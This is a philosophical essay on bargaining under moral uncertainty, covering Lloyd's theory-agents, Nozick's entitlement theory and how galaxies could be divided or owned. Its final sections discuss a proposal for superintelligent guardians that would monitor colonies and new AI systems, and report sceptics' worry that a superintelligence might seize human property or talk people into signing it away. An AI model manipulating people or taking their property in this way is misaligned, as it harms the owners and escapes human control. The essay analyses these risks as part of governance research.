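### Theory-agents and their endowments

Lloyd works out what the banker should do by imagining a small economy with one theory-agent for each moral theory in which the banker has any credence. Each theory-agent is certain that her own theory is true and ranks outcomes exactly as that theory does. She starts with a fraction of the banker's resources equal to the banker's credence in the theory. She can spend this endowment in any way open to the banker, trade it, or make contracts about how she and the others will use what they own. The appropriate choice for the banker is the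 sum of everything the theory-agents do once they have made the deals that suit them.

In the banker's case, the two theory-agents have no deals to make because neither can offer the other anything. One gives its 60 percent to global health, and the other gives its 40 percent to climate charities. The division of 100 equally valuable galaxies works the same way.

Agents can make deals when their theories differ about which resources or choices matter most. Someone choosing both a career and a charity, for example, has working hours to allocate as well as money. If one theory favours more climate researchers and the other favours more donations, their agents can trade hours for money. Agents can also gain by avoiding conflict. Suppose the agents for two theories, each with credence 0.5, must share 100 units of money, and each unit buys one of three goods. Under theory A, the first good is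 worth 10 per unit, the second 9 and the third −10. Theory B reverses the values of the first and third. If each agent buys her favourite, the gains and losses cancel and the outcome is worth 0 under both theories. If they agree to buy only the second good, the outcome is worth 900 under both.

Often several contracts would leave everyone better off, so the theory needs a rule for choosing among them. Lloyd tentatively adopts one called Position Maximin. The rule applies only to contracts that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a contract, and that can't be changed to benefit one agent without making another worse off. Each agent ranks these contracts from best to worst, and the rule selects the one whose lowest position in any agent's ranking is as high as possible. When two agents want to move in opposite directions along a single line, this is the midpoint. Lloyd chose the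 rule because it needs only rankings, so it can cover moral theories that do not assign numerical values to gambles.

### A contract about a later choice

Contracts can cover choices that the decision maker has not yet reached. In the example Lloyd calls "Priorities", she has 100 units of a resource that she must spend now, and she will receive another 100 later. Each unit buys good D or good E now, and E or good F later. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, and these credences will never change. If d, e and f are the total amounts she buys, theory A values the outcome at 10d + 2e + f, and theory B values it at d + 2e + 10f. The earlier choice therefore matters more on theory A, and the later one on theory B.

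Without a contract, A's agent buys 50 units of D now and 50 of E later, while B's agent buys 50 of E now and 50 of F later. Under Theory A, this is worth 500 for D, 200 for E and 50 for F. The total is the same under Theory B. With a contract, B's agent spends her first 50 units on D, and in return A's agent spends her later 50 on F.

| | Bought now | Bought later | Value on theory A | Value on theory B |
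|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 D, 50 E | 50 E, 50 F | 750 | 750 |
| Contract | 100 D | 100 F | 1,100 | 1,100 |

In effect, B's agent trades her say over the earlier choice for A's agent's say over the later one. But A's agent benefits first. B's gain depends on the decision maker buying 100 units of F when the time comes, even though half of her credence is in a theory on which buying E would be better.

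### When the evidence changes

In "Risk", unlike in "Priorities", the decision maker is uncertain whether the later choice will arise. She has 100 units to spend now on good G or good H, and a 20 percent chance of receiving another 100 units later, which she would have to spend on good I or good J. Her credence is again 0.5 in each theory. On theory A, the value of the outcome is 2g + h + i − 16j, so buying J is very bad. On theory B, the value is g + 2h − 6i + j.

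If the agents make no contract, each spends her half on what she likes best, and any later resources go half to I and half to J. A's agent has good reason to buy protection against J. Under the contract that Position Maximin selects, she spends her first 50 units on H instead of G. In return, B's agent promises that if her later 50 units arrive, she will spend 25.21 of them on I. They would then buy 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J. Given the 20 percent chance, A's agent gains only if the total of I is at least 64.71, and B's agent gains only if it is at most 85.71. The midpoint rule sets the total halfway between these limits, at 75.21.

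Suppose the extra resources do arrive. Lloyd considers two ways to spend them, which he calls the Obvious Response and the Nonobvious Response. Under the Obvious Response, the decision maker honours the contract and buys 75.21 units of I. Under the Nonobvious Response, she buys what the agents would have agreed to at the start if they had known the resources were coming. B's agent would then have driven a harder bargain, because she would have been giving up part of a guaranteed endowment instead of a 20 percent chance of one. The acceptable range for I shrinks to between 52.94 and 57.14, so the decision maker buys the midpoint, 55.04 units of I, and spends the rest on 44.96 units of J.

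Lloyd prefers the Nonobvious Response. He thinks it inappropriate for theory A to benefit later from gaps in the decision maker's earlier evidence, and he does not want her past evidence to govern her like a "dead hand".

His formulas also show how much value this loses. The table gives the value of each arrangement under each of the two theories, calculated at the start, when the later choice is only 20 percent likely.

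| If the later resources arrive | Units of I | Units of J | Expected value on theory A | Expected value on theory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Contract honoured | 75.21 | 24.79 | 35.71 | 114.71 |
| Contract redone on later evidence | 55.04 | 44.96 | −32.86 | 142.94 |

A's agent gives up all 50 units of G at the start. If the decision maker later redoes the contract, the agent gets only about 5 extra units of I in return instead of 25, and theory A would do better with no contract. The deal made sense only because the evidence was incomplete, since nobody can insure against something already known to be happening. An insurance company that reasoned as Lloyd does could cut the payment on a burned house on the grounds that it would not have sold the policy so cheaply had it known about the fire.

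Lloyd keeps the agents trading by stipulating that they believe contracts about future choices "will be rigorously enforced". A note explains that this is consistent with redoing the contract, because each choice has its own model and the old one goes out of date. The stipulation does make the theory consistent, but it also means that A's agent buys her insurance because of a belief that turns out to be false. Arguably this cheats nobody, since the agent is imaginary. But a real decision maker who can see at the start that she will redo the contract can also see that following the theory at both stages is worse by theory A's standards than never letting the agents bargain.

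### When the credences change

Lloyd treats a change of moral view in the same way. Suppose theory A's agent gives up resources today in return for resources tomorrow, and overnight the decision maker moves most of her credence from A to a third theory. Lloyd thinks A's agent should then lose much of what it was owed. He argues that a theory the decision maker has largely repudiated should no longer have extensive influence over what she ought to do, and that it would be wrong for her to be governed by "the dead hand of her past credences".

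To apply this, the decision maker remodels the whole sequence of choices she has faced, up to and including the present one. In each past choice, every theory-agent receives a share of the resources proportional to her current credence in that theory, along with the evidence available now. The agents may spend, trade and contract as before, including about later choices in the sequence, and they believe that contracts about choices still to come will hold. The decision maker then does whatever the agents do in the present choice, which is what she would do if she had always had her current credences and evidence.

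Lloyd gives no numerical example in which a change in credence conflicts with an existing contract, but "Priorities" can be adapted into one. Suppose the decision maker has bought the 100 units of D, as the contract required, and her credence in theory A then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. B's agent has kept her part of the contract and is waiting for 100 units of F. If the original contract stands, the decision maker buys all 100. If the decision maker ignores the past and divides the new resources by her present credences, she buys only 20 units of F and spends the other 80 on E.

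Lloyd's rule falls between these. In the revised history, A's agent owned 80 percent of the resources at both stages. The agents would still have found a contract worth making, because the early choice still matters more on theory A and the later one on theory B, but B's agent would have had less to offer. Position Maximin now selects about 66 units of F and 34 of E. The trade still affects the result, so the rule does more than divide the remaining resources afresh. But it gives B's agent a third less than she was due under the contract, even though she has fulfilled her side of it.

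The rule is simpler when the agents have nothing to trade. Suppose the decision maker uses 50 of the 100 galaxies, 30 for theory A's purposes and 20 for B's, and her credence in A then falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Theory A receives about 21 of the remaining 50, and it does not have to make up for the 9 or so galaxies it got from the first batch beyond what the new credence would have given it. It ends up with about 51 in total, which matches neither the old credence nor the new one. A theory whose agent spent early therefore loses less from a fall in credence than one whose agent saved, which savers could call unfair.

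The dead-hand argument is convincing about the future use of resources that nobody has bargained over. A donor who no longer believes in a charity's cause should feel free to cancel her monthly payment. The argument is weaker when there was a past deal, because one side has already given something up. In the adapted "Priorities", the first 100 units went to D, and the decision maker can't unspend them. If she refuses to let her past credences govern the second purchase, they will still have affected the first, and theory A will get the whole benefit of the old bargain while bearing only part of the burden.

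Lloyd could reply that theory A now has credence 0.8, so the decision maker should be glad that it did well. That is right from her present point of view, since she has little reason to regret the extra D or to want to compensate a view she thinks is probably false. But this reply defends the rule by appealing to what she believes now, and B's agent, who is certain of theory B, could not have accepted that as a reason when making the deal.

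### The later bargaining theory

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's paper, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo* in August 2025, presents Moral Marketplace Theory, a close relative of the 2022 theory. Each moral theory again has a representative who is "initially entitled" to a share of the decision maker's resources proportional to her credence in that theory. Representatives again depart from the proportional split only through contracts that benefit both parties.

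The main technical change Kaczmarek and colleagues make is to choose a contract using the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no contract. An outcome in which both sides gain 4 has a product of 16, so it is chosen over one in which they gain 2 and 6, where the product is 12. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a hundred does not change which outcome is chosen, so a theory cannot dominate the decision merely because its values are enormous. This method limits them to theories whose values fit a numerical scale.

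In their example, a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should fund contraception. If she gives half her money to each, the effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria do some good according to both theories, and under the Nash solution she spends all her money on them.

The paper contains no rule for credences that change over time. It comes closest when it discusses which choices to treat as a single decision, using an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Jenny's credence is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. The first choice is much more important on the common-sense theory,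 and the second is much more important on the utilitarian theory. Bargaining over both at once leads her to let the two die and fund the prevention of extinction, which follows each theory on the choice it ranks as more important. If she takes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both actions together, so she should follow the joint plan.

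It is not clear what she should do if she lets the two die and then loses most of her confidence in utilitarianism before she makes the donation. After the first action, the donation could count as a new decision with new endowments, and the common-sense theory would then probably prevail in both choices. If the plan still holds, a theory she has mostly abandoned will determine where a million dollars goes. Under the 2022 rule, she would work through both choices again with her present credences, but the *Ergo* paper neither repeats nor rejects that rule.

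The choice of bargaining solution also affects how much a theory's agent loses when the decision maker's credences change. In "Risk", the Nash solution gives the same figures as Position Maximin, 75.21 and 55.04. In the adapted version of "Priorities", the two solutions differ. With a credence of 0.8 in theory A and the same revised history, the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, has the decision maker buy all 100 units of F, as the original contract required. Lloyd's rule for changed credences can therefore leave B's agent with everything she was promised or with two-thirds of it, depending on the bargaining solution, which he chooses only tentatively.

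### Property without a title

Lloyd's theory does not give theory-agents property in Nozick's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nozick as saying that the core of a property right in something is "the right to determine what shall be done with" it. A theory-agent has this right within a single choice, where she can spend her endowment as she likes and the others can influence her only by offering something in return. But she has no secure claim on what the decision maker will do next, because the next choice has a new model in which her endowment may be smaller.

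The encyclopedia also describes two ways of protecting a claim: a property rule, which forbids taking a thing without its owner's consent, and a liability rule, which allows others to take it if they compensate the owner. Neither rule protects a theory-agent's share over time. When the decision maker's credence in theory A falls, A's agent loses galaxies without consenting or being compensated.

Her claims also depend on the wrong kind of history. Nozick bases a title on what people actually did, whereas Lloyd bases it on what imaginary agents would have done if the decision maker had always thought as she does now. Suppose that in "Priorities" the decision maker ignores the contract at the first stage and buys no D. B's agent has then delivered nothing, yet Lloyd himself holds that the decision maker should still buy 100 units of F at the second stage. He thinks A's agent "gets what she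 paid for" anyway, because she settled what it was appropriate to do, even though the decision maker did something else. In a dispute between two people about real goods, a seller who never delivered could hardly demand full payment.

In Nozick's terms, the principle behind the endowments is patterned, since it fits his formula as "to each theory according to present credence". It is not an end-state principle, because the sizes of the shares do not show whether the larger one has gone to the more credible theory. Nor is it historical in his sense, because nothing a theory-agent does earns her a larger endowment. Although it re-runs past choices, it takes from the past only the choices the decision maker faced and the resources she had. It is not a time-slice principle in Schmidtz's sense either, because it covers a whole sequence of choices, although it takes its weights from the last one.

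The pattern applies only to endowments. The agents then trade freely, and the result can be far from proportional. In "Priorities", B's agent controls the entire second purchase on a credence of one half. Free exchange has upset the pattern, as in the Chamberlain story. Lloyd accepts this for as long as the model lasts, then restores the pattern for the next choice. Nozick asked why, if people may keep what others give them only for a limited time, they should be allowed to keep it at all. Lloyd can answer that ownership in his theory is a device for finding a good compromise among the decision maker's present beliefs, so it is no longer needed once she has made her choice.

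That answer is available because theory-agents are not people. Nozick's objection to taking from one person to benefit another rests on what he called "the fact of our separate existences". Each person has her own life to lead, and another person's gain does not make up for her loss. Two moral theories held by one person have no separate lives. When the decision maker moves 17 galaxies from one theory to the other, she betrays no one, though she may have planned badly. If A and B are communities that signed an agreement, people on both sides may have relied on it, and a third party's loss of confidence in A's values would be a strange reason to take galaxies away from A.

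## Applying the argument to shares of the cosmos

A 60/40 division of 100 galaxies between A and B can stop matching the intended pattern in two ways. A and B may spend or trade galaxies, so that their holdings are no longer split 60/40. Or the decision maker's credences may shift, so that the pattern itself changes while the holdings stay the same. Someone who cares only about the pattern will move galaxies in both cases. Nozick's Chamberlain argument gives her a reason to hesitate after spending or trade, but almost none after a change in credences.

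### When holdings change and the pattern does not

Suppose A uses up 30 of its 60 galaxies, say by burning the fuel in their stars, while B leaves all 40 of its own untouched. Restoring the 60/40 split over the remaining 70 galaxies gives A 42 and B 28, so B loses 12 galaxies to A because A used up some of its own.

The Chamberlain argument carries over with little change. B was entitled to its 40 galaxies under the original division and has done nothing objectionable with them. If A may now take 12 of them, it must have a claim to them, and only A's burning its own galaxies could have produced that claim. A also has a weak case for help, because it did not lose its galaxies through bad luck and has already benefited from the ones it burned.

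A believer in the pattern can reply that the division gave B 40 percent of whatever there is, not 40 particular galaxies. That is consistent, but it makes saving a bad idea. For each galaxy A burns, A loses only 0.6 of a galaxy after the reset, because B loses the other 0.4. A party with a tenth of the total would bear only a tenth of the loss from its own spending. If A burns half of its holding before every reset and B never burns anything, B's 40 galaxies shrink to 28 after one reset, 19.6 after two and 13.7 after three. B would do better to start burning its galaxies too, even if it has no good use for them yet.

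The believer could avoid this by applying the 60/40 pattern to everything each party has ever received, including what it has used up. A has then received 60 galaxies and B 40, so no galaxies need to be transferred. But the believer must also decide how to count trades. Suppose A pays B ten galaxies for works of art that only B's people can make. If the ten count as something B received, the pattern is broken and B must give them back, as in the Chamberlain case. If they count as part of A's share that A has used, the pattern applies only to the starting division, and an entitlement theorist could accept whatever follows from that division.

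Some trades would be less innocent than buying a ticket. Lloyd discussed one kind with readers on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website where he posted a summary of his paper. Lloyd thinks theory-agents already take account of the harm they do by one another's standards. If A plans a use for its galaxies that B finds terrible, B can offer A something in exchange for changing the plan, and A gives up that offer if it goes ahead. A comment in the same discussion raises the problem of extortion. A might be almost indifferent between two uses, and threaten the one that horrifies B only because B will give something up to prevent it. The comment suggests that B should not have to give up much more than the difference between the two uses is worth to A. Suppose that difference is a tenth of a galaxy and A extracts five galaxies. The holdings are now 65 and 35, and an entitlement theorist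 has to decide whether they arose by just steps before she can defend them.

### When the pattern changes and holdings do not

Suppose that nobody has burned or traded anything, and the decision maker's credence in theory A falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Shares proportional to credence are now 50 galaxies each, so ten galaxies pass from A to B.

Most of the Chamberlain argument does not apply here, because it depends on voluntary payments and nobody has paid anyone. Someone who believes that shares should be proportional to credences can easily explain what went wrong with the 60/40 split. Its justice depended on matching the credences, and it no longer matches them.

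Nozick's principle that just steps preserve justice was persuasive in the Chamberlain case because rejecting it seemed to override the fans' choices. The principle could also be applied when there are no steps, to argue that if a 60/40 split was just yesterday and nobody has done anything since, it is just today. But then there are no choices to respect, so the principle's only support is the idea that a title remains valid after the reason for granting it is gone, which believers in credence-proportional shares deny.

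The shares that ordinary patterned principles assign can change in the same way. If people should hold resources in proportion to need, a woman who falls seriously ill is due more than before, even though no one has done anything with their holdings. An entitlement theorist will object to taking the extra from her healthy neighbours, but needs some other argument, such as Nozick's claim that redistribution makes people part-owners of one another.

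The complaint about continual interference extends to this case, up to a point. A decision maker who keeps thinking about ethics will keep changing her mind, and each change calls for another reset. But these resets differ from the ones that A's spending causes. B could predict that it would lose 12 galaxies as soon as it saw A burning 30, whereas someone who updates by Bayes' theorem cannot expect her credence in a theory to rise or fall on average. If her credence in theory A is 0.6, the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must also be 0.6. So she can be fairly sure that galaxies will change hands without expecting either theory to end up with fewer.

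Both changes may happen together, and the result can be misleading. Suppose A burns 30 galaxies and the credences then move to 50/50. An equal division of the remaining 70 gives each side 35, so B loses five galaxies even though the decision maker has become more confident in theory B. B loses 12 because A burned the 30 galaxies and gains seven because the credences changed. Someone persuaded by Nozick could object to the loss of 12 but accept the gain of seven.

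### The complaint on behalf of savers

In the discussion under Lloyd's summary, a commenter took the rule for changed credences to mean that shares would always track credences. The commenter asked whether this was unfair to theory-agents who put more effort into "growing or preserving their resources". The agents could all agree to save, but some theories give the future more weight than others do, and the agents for those theories "will effectively be forced to transfer wealth to those that spend more". An agent who ran up a large debt could likewise pass some of it on to the others.

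This is B's complaint about the 12 galaxies, and it arises even if the credences never change. But the commenter was not asking for permanent titles, and thought that if a theory lost almost all of its support, its agent should give up some of its gains as well as its initial endowment.

Lloyd's wording does not settle whether the complaint is fair. Each agent receives a share of "the decision maker's resources" in a given choice, and that phrase could cover everything the decision maker has at the time, including what an agent saved earlier. On that reading, savings go into a common pool that the agents divide again at each choice, and B does lose its 12 galaxies. But the phrase could also cover only newly arrived resources, with each agent keeping a separate account of what she has not yet spent. Lloyd's two-stage examples do not show which reading is right, because in both of them the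 agents must spend everything as soon as they get it. He does let agents accumulate resources in his example of someone choosing a career and a charity together, where an agent can earn wages with her share of the working hours, add them to her share of the savings and donate the total. This is only weak evidence for separate accounts, because it happens within a single choice, but separate accounts also fit better with Lloyd's idea that agents own their endowments and may use them as they see fit.

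With separate accounts, the savers' complaint disappears as long as the credences stay at 60/40. A has 30 galaxies left, B has 40, and neither owes the other anything. A different problem appears if the credences move to 50/50 after A has burned its 30. In Lloyd's revised history, where the new credences apply from the start, each agent began with 50. If A's agent would again have burned half of her holding, she burned 25, and 75 galaxies should remain, but only 70 do. Lloyd tells the decision maker to do whatever the agents do in the present choice, but the agents are using 75 galaxies between them, five of which no longer exist.

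The revised history leaves A with 25 galaxies and B with 50. She could scale these figures down to the real 70 by giving A a third, about 23, and B the other 47. This goes beyond the rule, but it seems a sensible extension, and it lets B benefit from both its saving and its higher credence. However, it requires her to guess how much A's agent would have spent if that agent had been poorer.

### Two ways to repair the rule

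The commenter proposed dropping the revised history and adjusting the actual holdings whenever the credences change. One method is to change each theory's holding by the same factor as its credence, then scale all the holdings so that they add up to the whole. If a theory's credence has risen by a third, its holding is multiplied by four-thirds before scaling. A theory with holding *s* whose credence has changed by a factor *f* therefore receives *fs* divided by the sum of *fs* over all the theories.

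Suppose a decision maker's credences in three theories change from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Theory 1's agent has saved more than theory 2's, so just before the change the three agents hold 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 of the total resources. Multiplying each holding by the ratio of the theory's new credence to its old one gives 0.533, 0.133 and 0.4. These add up to 1.067, so they are scaled down to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. Theory 3's agent loses a fortieth of all the resources, although it has done nothing and the credence in its theory has not changed.

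The commenter foresaw this and thought it a serious drawback. It happens because the theory that became more credible was a saver, so its increase applied to an unusually large holding. If theory 2 had been the saver, theory 3 would have gained. The method is less arbitrary than it looks, because it is Bayes' theorem with holdings in place of the old credences. The new holdings are the credences someone would have reached by starting at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and updating on the same evidence. If the decision maker later returns to her old credences, each theory returns to its old holding. But a theory that has spent everything stays at zero however credible it becomes, and a theory in debt goes further into debt as its credence rises.

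The other method adds the change in a theory's credence to its holding, so a theory whose credence has risen by 0.1 gains 0.1. The changes in credence sum to zero, so no scaling is necessary. In the example, the holdings become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and Theory 3's holding is unchanged. This method in effect divides each holding into an allowance that changes with the theory's credence and a surplus or shortfall that its agent keeps permanently.

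Changing a theory's holding by the same amount as its credence treats spenders harshly. If a theory holds 0.05 when its credence falls from 0.3 to 0.2, its holding becomes −0.05. It then owes a twentieth of the universe, even though the decision maker still gives it a one-in-five chance of being true. The method also lets savers keep too much. A theory that has built up a holding of 0.6 on a credence of 0.3 still has 0.3 after the decision maker rejects it completely.

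The commenter listed some minimum conditions for a better rule. A theory should not lose resources unless its credence falls, and a theory with some resources and some remaining credence should not end up with nothing or in debt. A theory that loses nearly all of its credence should give up nearly all of its resources, and small changes in credence should have small effects. One suggestion was to use the adding method but stop at zero, then average the result with that of the multiplying method. Averaging would still take some resources from theory 3.

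A simpler mixture comes closer. A theory that loses some fraction of its credence gives up the same fraction of its holding, and the theories whose credences rose divide what is given up in proportion to their gains. Theory 2 has lost a third of its credence, so it gives a third of its 0.2 holding to theory 1.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
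| New credence | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Holding before the change | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Multiplying | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Adding | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Losers pay a fraction | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.4 |

Under this rule, no theory goes into debt, theories whose credence is unchanged keep their holdings, and a theory that loses all its credence loses everything. But if the decision maker changes her mind and then changes it back, the holdings do not return to their original values. When the credences go back to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, theory 1 loses a quarter of its 0.467, and the holdings become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4. Theory 1's holdings originally exceeded its credence by 0.1, and one temporary change of mind has halved that lead. A second would halve it again. An indecisive decision maker would therefore gradually wipe out the advantage of saving, even if she always returned to the same view.

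No rule can satisfy all of the commenter's conditions in every case. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.01 has acquired 40 of the remaining galaxies by saving, and the decision maker then rejects it. The theory should lose all 40, but they must go to theories whose credences have barely changed, and the conditions require small changes in credence to have small effects. The more holdings differ from credences, the more a rule must either ignore the savers' entitlements when credences later change or protect the holdings of a theory that hardly anyone believes.

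### Persons and theories as holders

The decision maker could avoid these difficulties by asking who originally owned the galaxies. If A and B are theories she gives some credence to, they never owned any. She controlled all 100, and the 60/40 split was her plan for using them. When her credence in theory A falls to 0.5, she changes the plan for ten galaxies without transferring ownership to anyone. An entitlement theorist thinks owners may do as they like with their property, so he should accept this change and object to anyone who tried to hold her to the old plan.

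She can give theory A lasting protection only by giving galaxies to somebody. If she gives 60 of them to a foundation that exists to promote theory A, its trustees own them, and she cannot take ten back when her confidence drops. Unlike the imaginary agent for theory A, the trustees are people who accepted a gift and may have built their lives around it.

People who change their minds, by contrast, keep their property. Suppose 100 settlers own one galaxy each, and 60 of them believe theory A while 40 believe theory B. Ten of A's believers then switch to theory B. They keep their galaxies but use them differently, so 50 galaxies now serve each theory. Resetting to 50/50 would have produced the same split, but here nobody has lost any property.

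The figures match only because every settler had the same amount. If A's believers had each burned half a galaxy beforehand, the ten who changed their minds would bring only five galaxies' worth of resources to theory B. That would leave 25 for theory A's purposes and 45 for theory B's, whereas a reset would give each theory 35. Secure titles let people redirect their resources when their beliefs change, but those who have saved more have more to direct.

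This also shows that a community's title does little to protect its values. If A is a group of people who own 60 galaxies, their grandchildren may inherit all 60 but prefer theory B, leaving no galaxies devoted to theory A even though the title is intact. A 60/40 agreement of this kind is therefore unsuitable for anyone who wants to secure a future for theory A rather than for a particular group of people.

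Communities also differ from theories in that they can consent to a division, or to later changes in it. In a passage that Lloyd quotes, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical", and they doubt that there is any fact about what would happen if the theories failed to reach a deal.

On Lloyd's assumptions, the imaginary agents would themselves welcome resetting. He returns to the case in which two agents compromise on a good that makes the outcome worth 900 on both theories. He now supposes that the decision maker can first pay an infallible oracle to tell her which theory is true. The agent whose theory is true will then get all the money and can buy her favourite good, leaving an outcome worth 1,000 less the fee on her theory. Each agent is certain of her own theory and expects to win, so both want to consult the oracle at any fee below 100.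 In a comment on the EA Forum, Lloyd explains that the loser is "still just as certain" as before, but no longer receives any resources.

The same thing happens with fallible evidence. Suppose the decision maker is about to examine an argument that will turn out to be sound with probability 0.4 if theory A is true and 0.8 if theory B is true. If it is sound, her credence in A will fall from 0.6 to 0.43, and if it is not, her credence will rise to 0.82. She expects A's share to average 60 galaxies. A's agent, who is certain that A is true, expects about 66. B's agent expects about 49 for B instead of the present 40. Both agents would therefore vote to reset the shares after she examines the argument, even though their expectations add up to about 115 galaxies and there are only 100.

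Such a vote would be unanimous, but it would only weakly support resetting, because Lloyd defines the agents as overconfident. Real communities with strong convictions might also agree out of overconfidence. The side that turned out to be wrong would then have to leave galaxies where its people lived, and their earlier certainty of winning would be little comfort to them.

### Enforcement across millions of light years

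Nozick objected that patterns require continual interference with people's lives, but such interference would be impossible between galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light years away, so an instruction to move from 60/40 to 50/50 would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive. If the decision maker on Earth revised her credences every thousand years, about 2,500 instructions would be in transit at any moment, each out of date before it arrived. The officials who carried one out might find that A had already used up the galaxy, or that A's people had lived there for longer than our species has existed.

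Distance also makes property titles harder to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) considers an aggressor who conquers an occupied galaxy. The neighbours may not learn of it and prepare a response for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources punishing a distant aggressor. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to prevent violations rather than punish them.

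Forethought's proposal develops an idea from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a guardian, an artificial superintelligence that enforces a narrow set of rules. Forethought names it after Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The guardian would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and the building of new AI systems, and it would let no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself on board. It would stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others, doing anything that might destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

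If secure titles require such guardians, then titles, like patterns, require continual interference. A system that monitors every large factory in a galaxy is at least as intrusive as a tax office. Forethought admits that the surveillance would have to be extensive and that some people would find it incompatible with freedom or privacy. An entitlement theorist is not responsible for all of it, since much of it would serve to prevent catastrophes rather than protect property, but she cannot claim that only patterned principles require continual interference.

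Without guardians, titles do have an advantage, but only for galaxies that people already occupy. Forethought thinks star systems might be able to govern themselves without much fear of conquest if weapons technology favours defenders. Then A could hold on to its occupied galaxies unaided, and an authority that wanted to move ten of them to B would have to fight a war in which A had the advantage. But if B leaves its 40 galaxies untouched to save them for later, A's probes can reach them first. Nozick's argument supports the saver's title most clearly, but the saver is also the owner who most needs someone else to enforce it.

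Distance also weakens Nozick's claim that free people will constantly upset a pattern by trading. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote some resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in Andromeda, agrees to run computer copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep making hedonium for two million years before he finds out. People who cannot check or enforce such bargains will make few of them, so holdings will change mainly because their owners use up their resources at different rates. Under the proposal, traders could ask the guardians to enforce their contracts. Trade between galaxies could then produce inequality, as it does in Nozick's Chamberlain story.

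The guardians could also carry out resets. Forethought already wants them to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after everyone has voted for a new prohibition, and says they might collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research. If they can collect taxes, they can also transfer galaxies. The important difference is that a guardian protecting titles can leave home with a list of who owns what and needs updates only when the owners trade, while one following somebody's credences needs a message each time they change. Those messages reach different places at different times. If one of A's galaxies is 2.5 million light years from Earth and another is 500 million, the two guardians will apply different shares for almost 500 million years after each revision. Eventually the expansion of the universe will carry some galaxies so far apart that no message can pass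 between them. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off at that point, and resets across those distances would have to end then anyway.

Forethought says a bad code that is hard to change could permanently block moral progress, while a code that is too easy to change would let rogue actors rewrite it. Identical guardians might all share one fatal bug, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one fails. Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme unless engineers could guarantee that a guardian would enforce only its narrow rules.

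### Whether human titles would survive

That guarantee matters because the guardian would be strong enough to take everything. Some people already expect to exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies one day. Sceptics answer that property has always rested on somebody's power to defend it, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any owner, court or army. The Aztecs' wealth did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could probably talk people into signing their property away. Many such systems might respect one another's property and still ignore ours.

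Others think human property could last in some scenarios. If developers succeed in building superintelligent systems that obey the law and follow published rules of conduct, governments and companies could ask those systems how to get through the transition safely. Money and ownership might then continue because the people in charge benefit from them and nobody has time to set up an alternative. This depends on making such systems reliably follow their rules, which the sceptics regard as the main difficulty.

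The sceptics' doubt mostly applies to both titles and patterns. A machine that ignored A's title to 60 galaxies would also have no reason to move ten of them to B because a human had changed her mind about ethics. But the sceptics add that even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it came to power. An entitlement theorist would disagree, because he thinks a caring AI should look into how people got their holdings before moving anything. A house or a savings account has a history to look into, but nobody has yet been to the galaxies, and a claim to one is so far only a company share or a signature on an agreement.

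## How unclaimed galaxies could come to be owned

Suppose a third community, C, took no part in the agreement that gave A 60 galaxies and B 40. C's ships later reach one of A's 60, which nobody from A has visited, and C's people begin to build there. A objects, citing the agreement. C's people reply that neither A nor B owned the galaxies, so they could not assign them to each other.

A has a title that C must respect only if something other than the signatures made the galaxy A's. Philosophers have traced property to working on unowned things or using them first, to an agreement among everyone, and to public authority or settled social rules.

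### Labour and first use

The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* of 1689, tried to show how people could come to own parts of a world that God had given to everyone in common, without everyone's consent. He starts from the claim that each person owns her body and therefore its work. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak joins her work to them, and since nobody else has a right to that work, nobody else has a right to the acorns. Locke considers whether they became hers when she digested them, ate them, boiled them or brought them home, and answers that if gathering them did not make them hers, nothing she did later could. Likewise, a farmer owns as much land as he tills and can use the product of.

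Locke sets two limits on claiming unowned resources. There must be "enough, and as good left in common for others", and nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils. If the grass on an enclosed field rots uncut, the field counts as waste, and anyone else may take it over.

This account favours C, whose people are building in the galaxy, over A, which has never been there. It also gives no title to anyone who saves galaxies for later by leaving them untouched, as B might do with its 40. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the light, so an empty galaxy resembles the field of rotting grass. B might acquire title by sending machines to put out the stars and store the fuel, since Locke lets people hoard things that do not spoil, such as gold.

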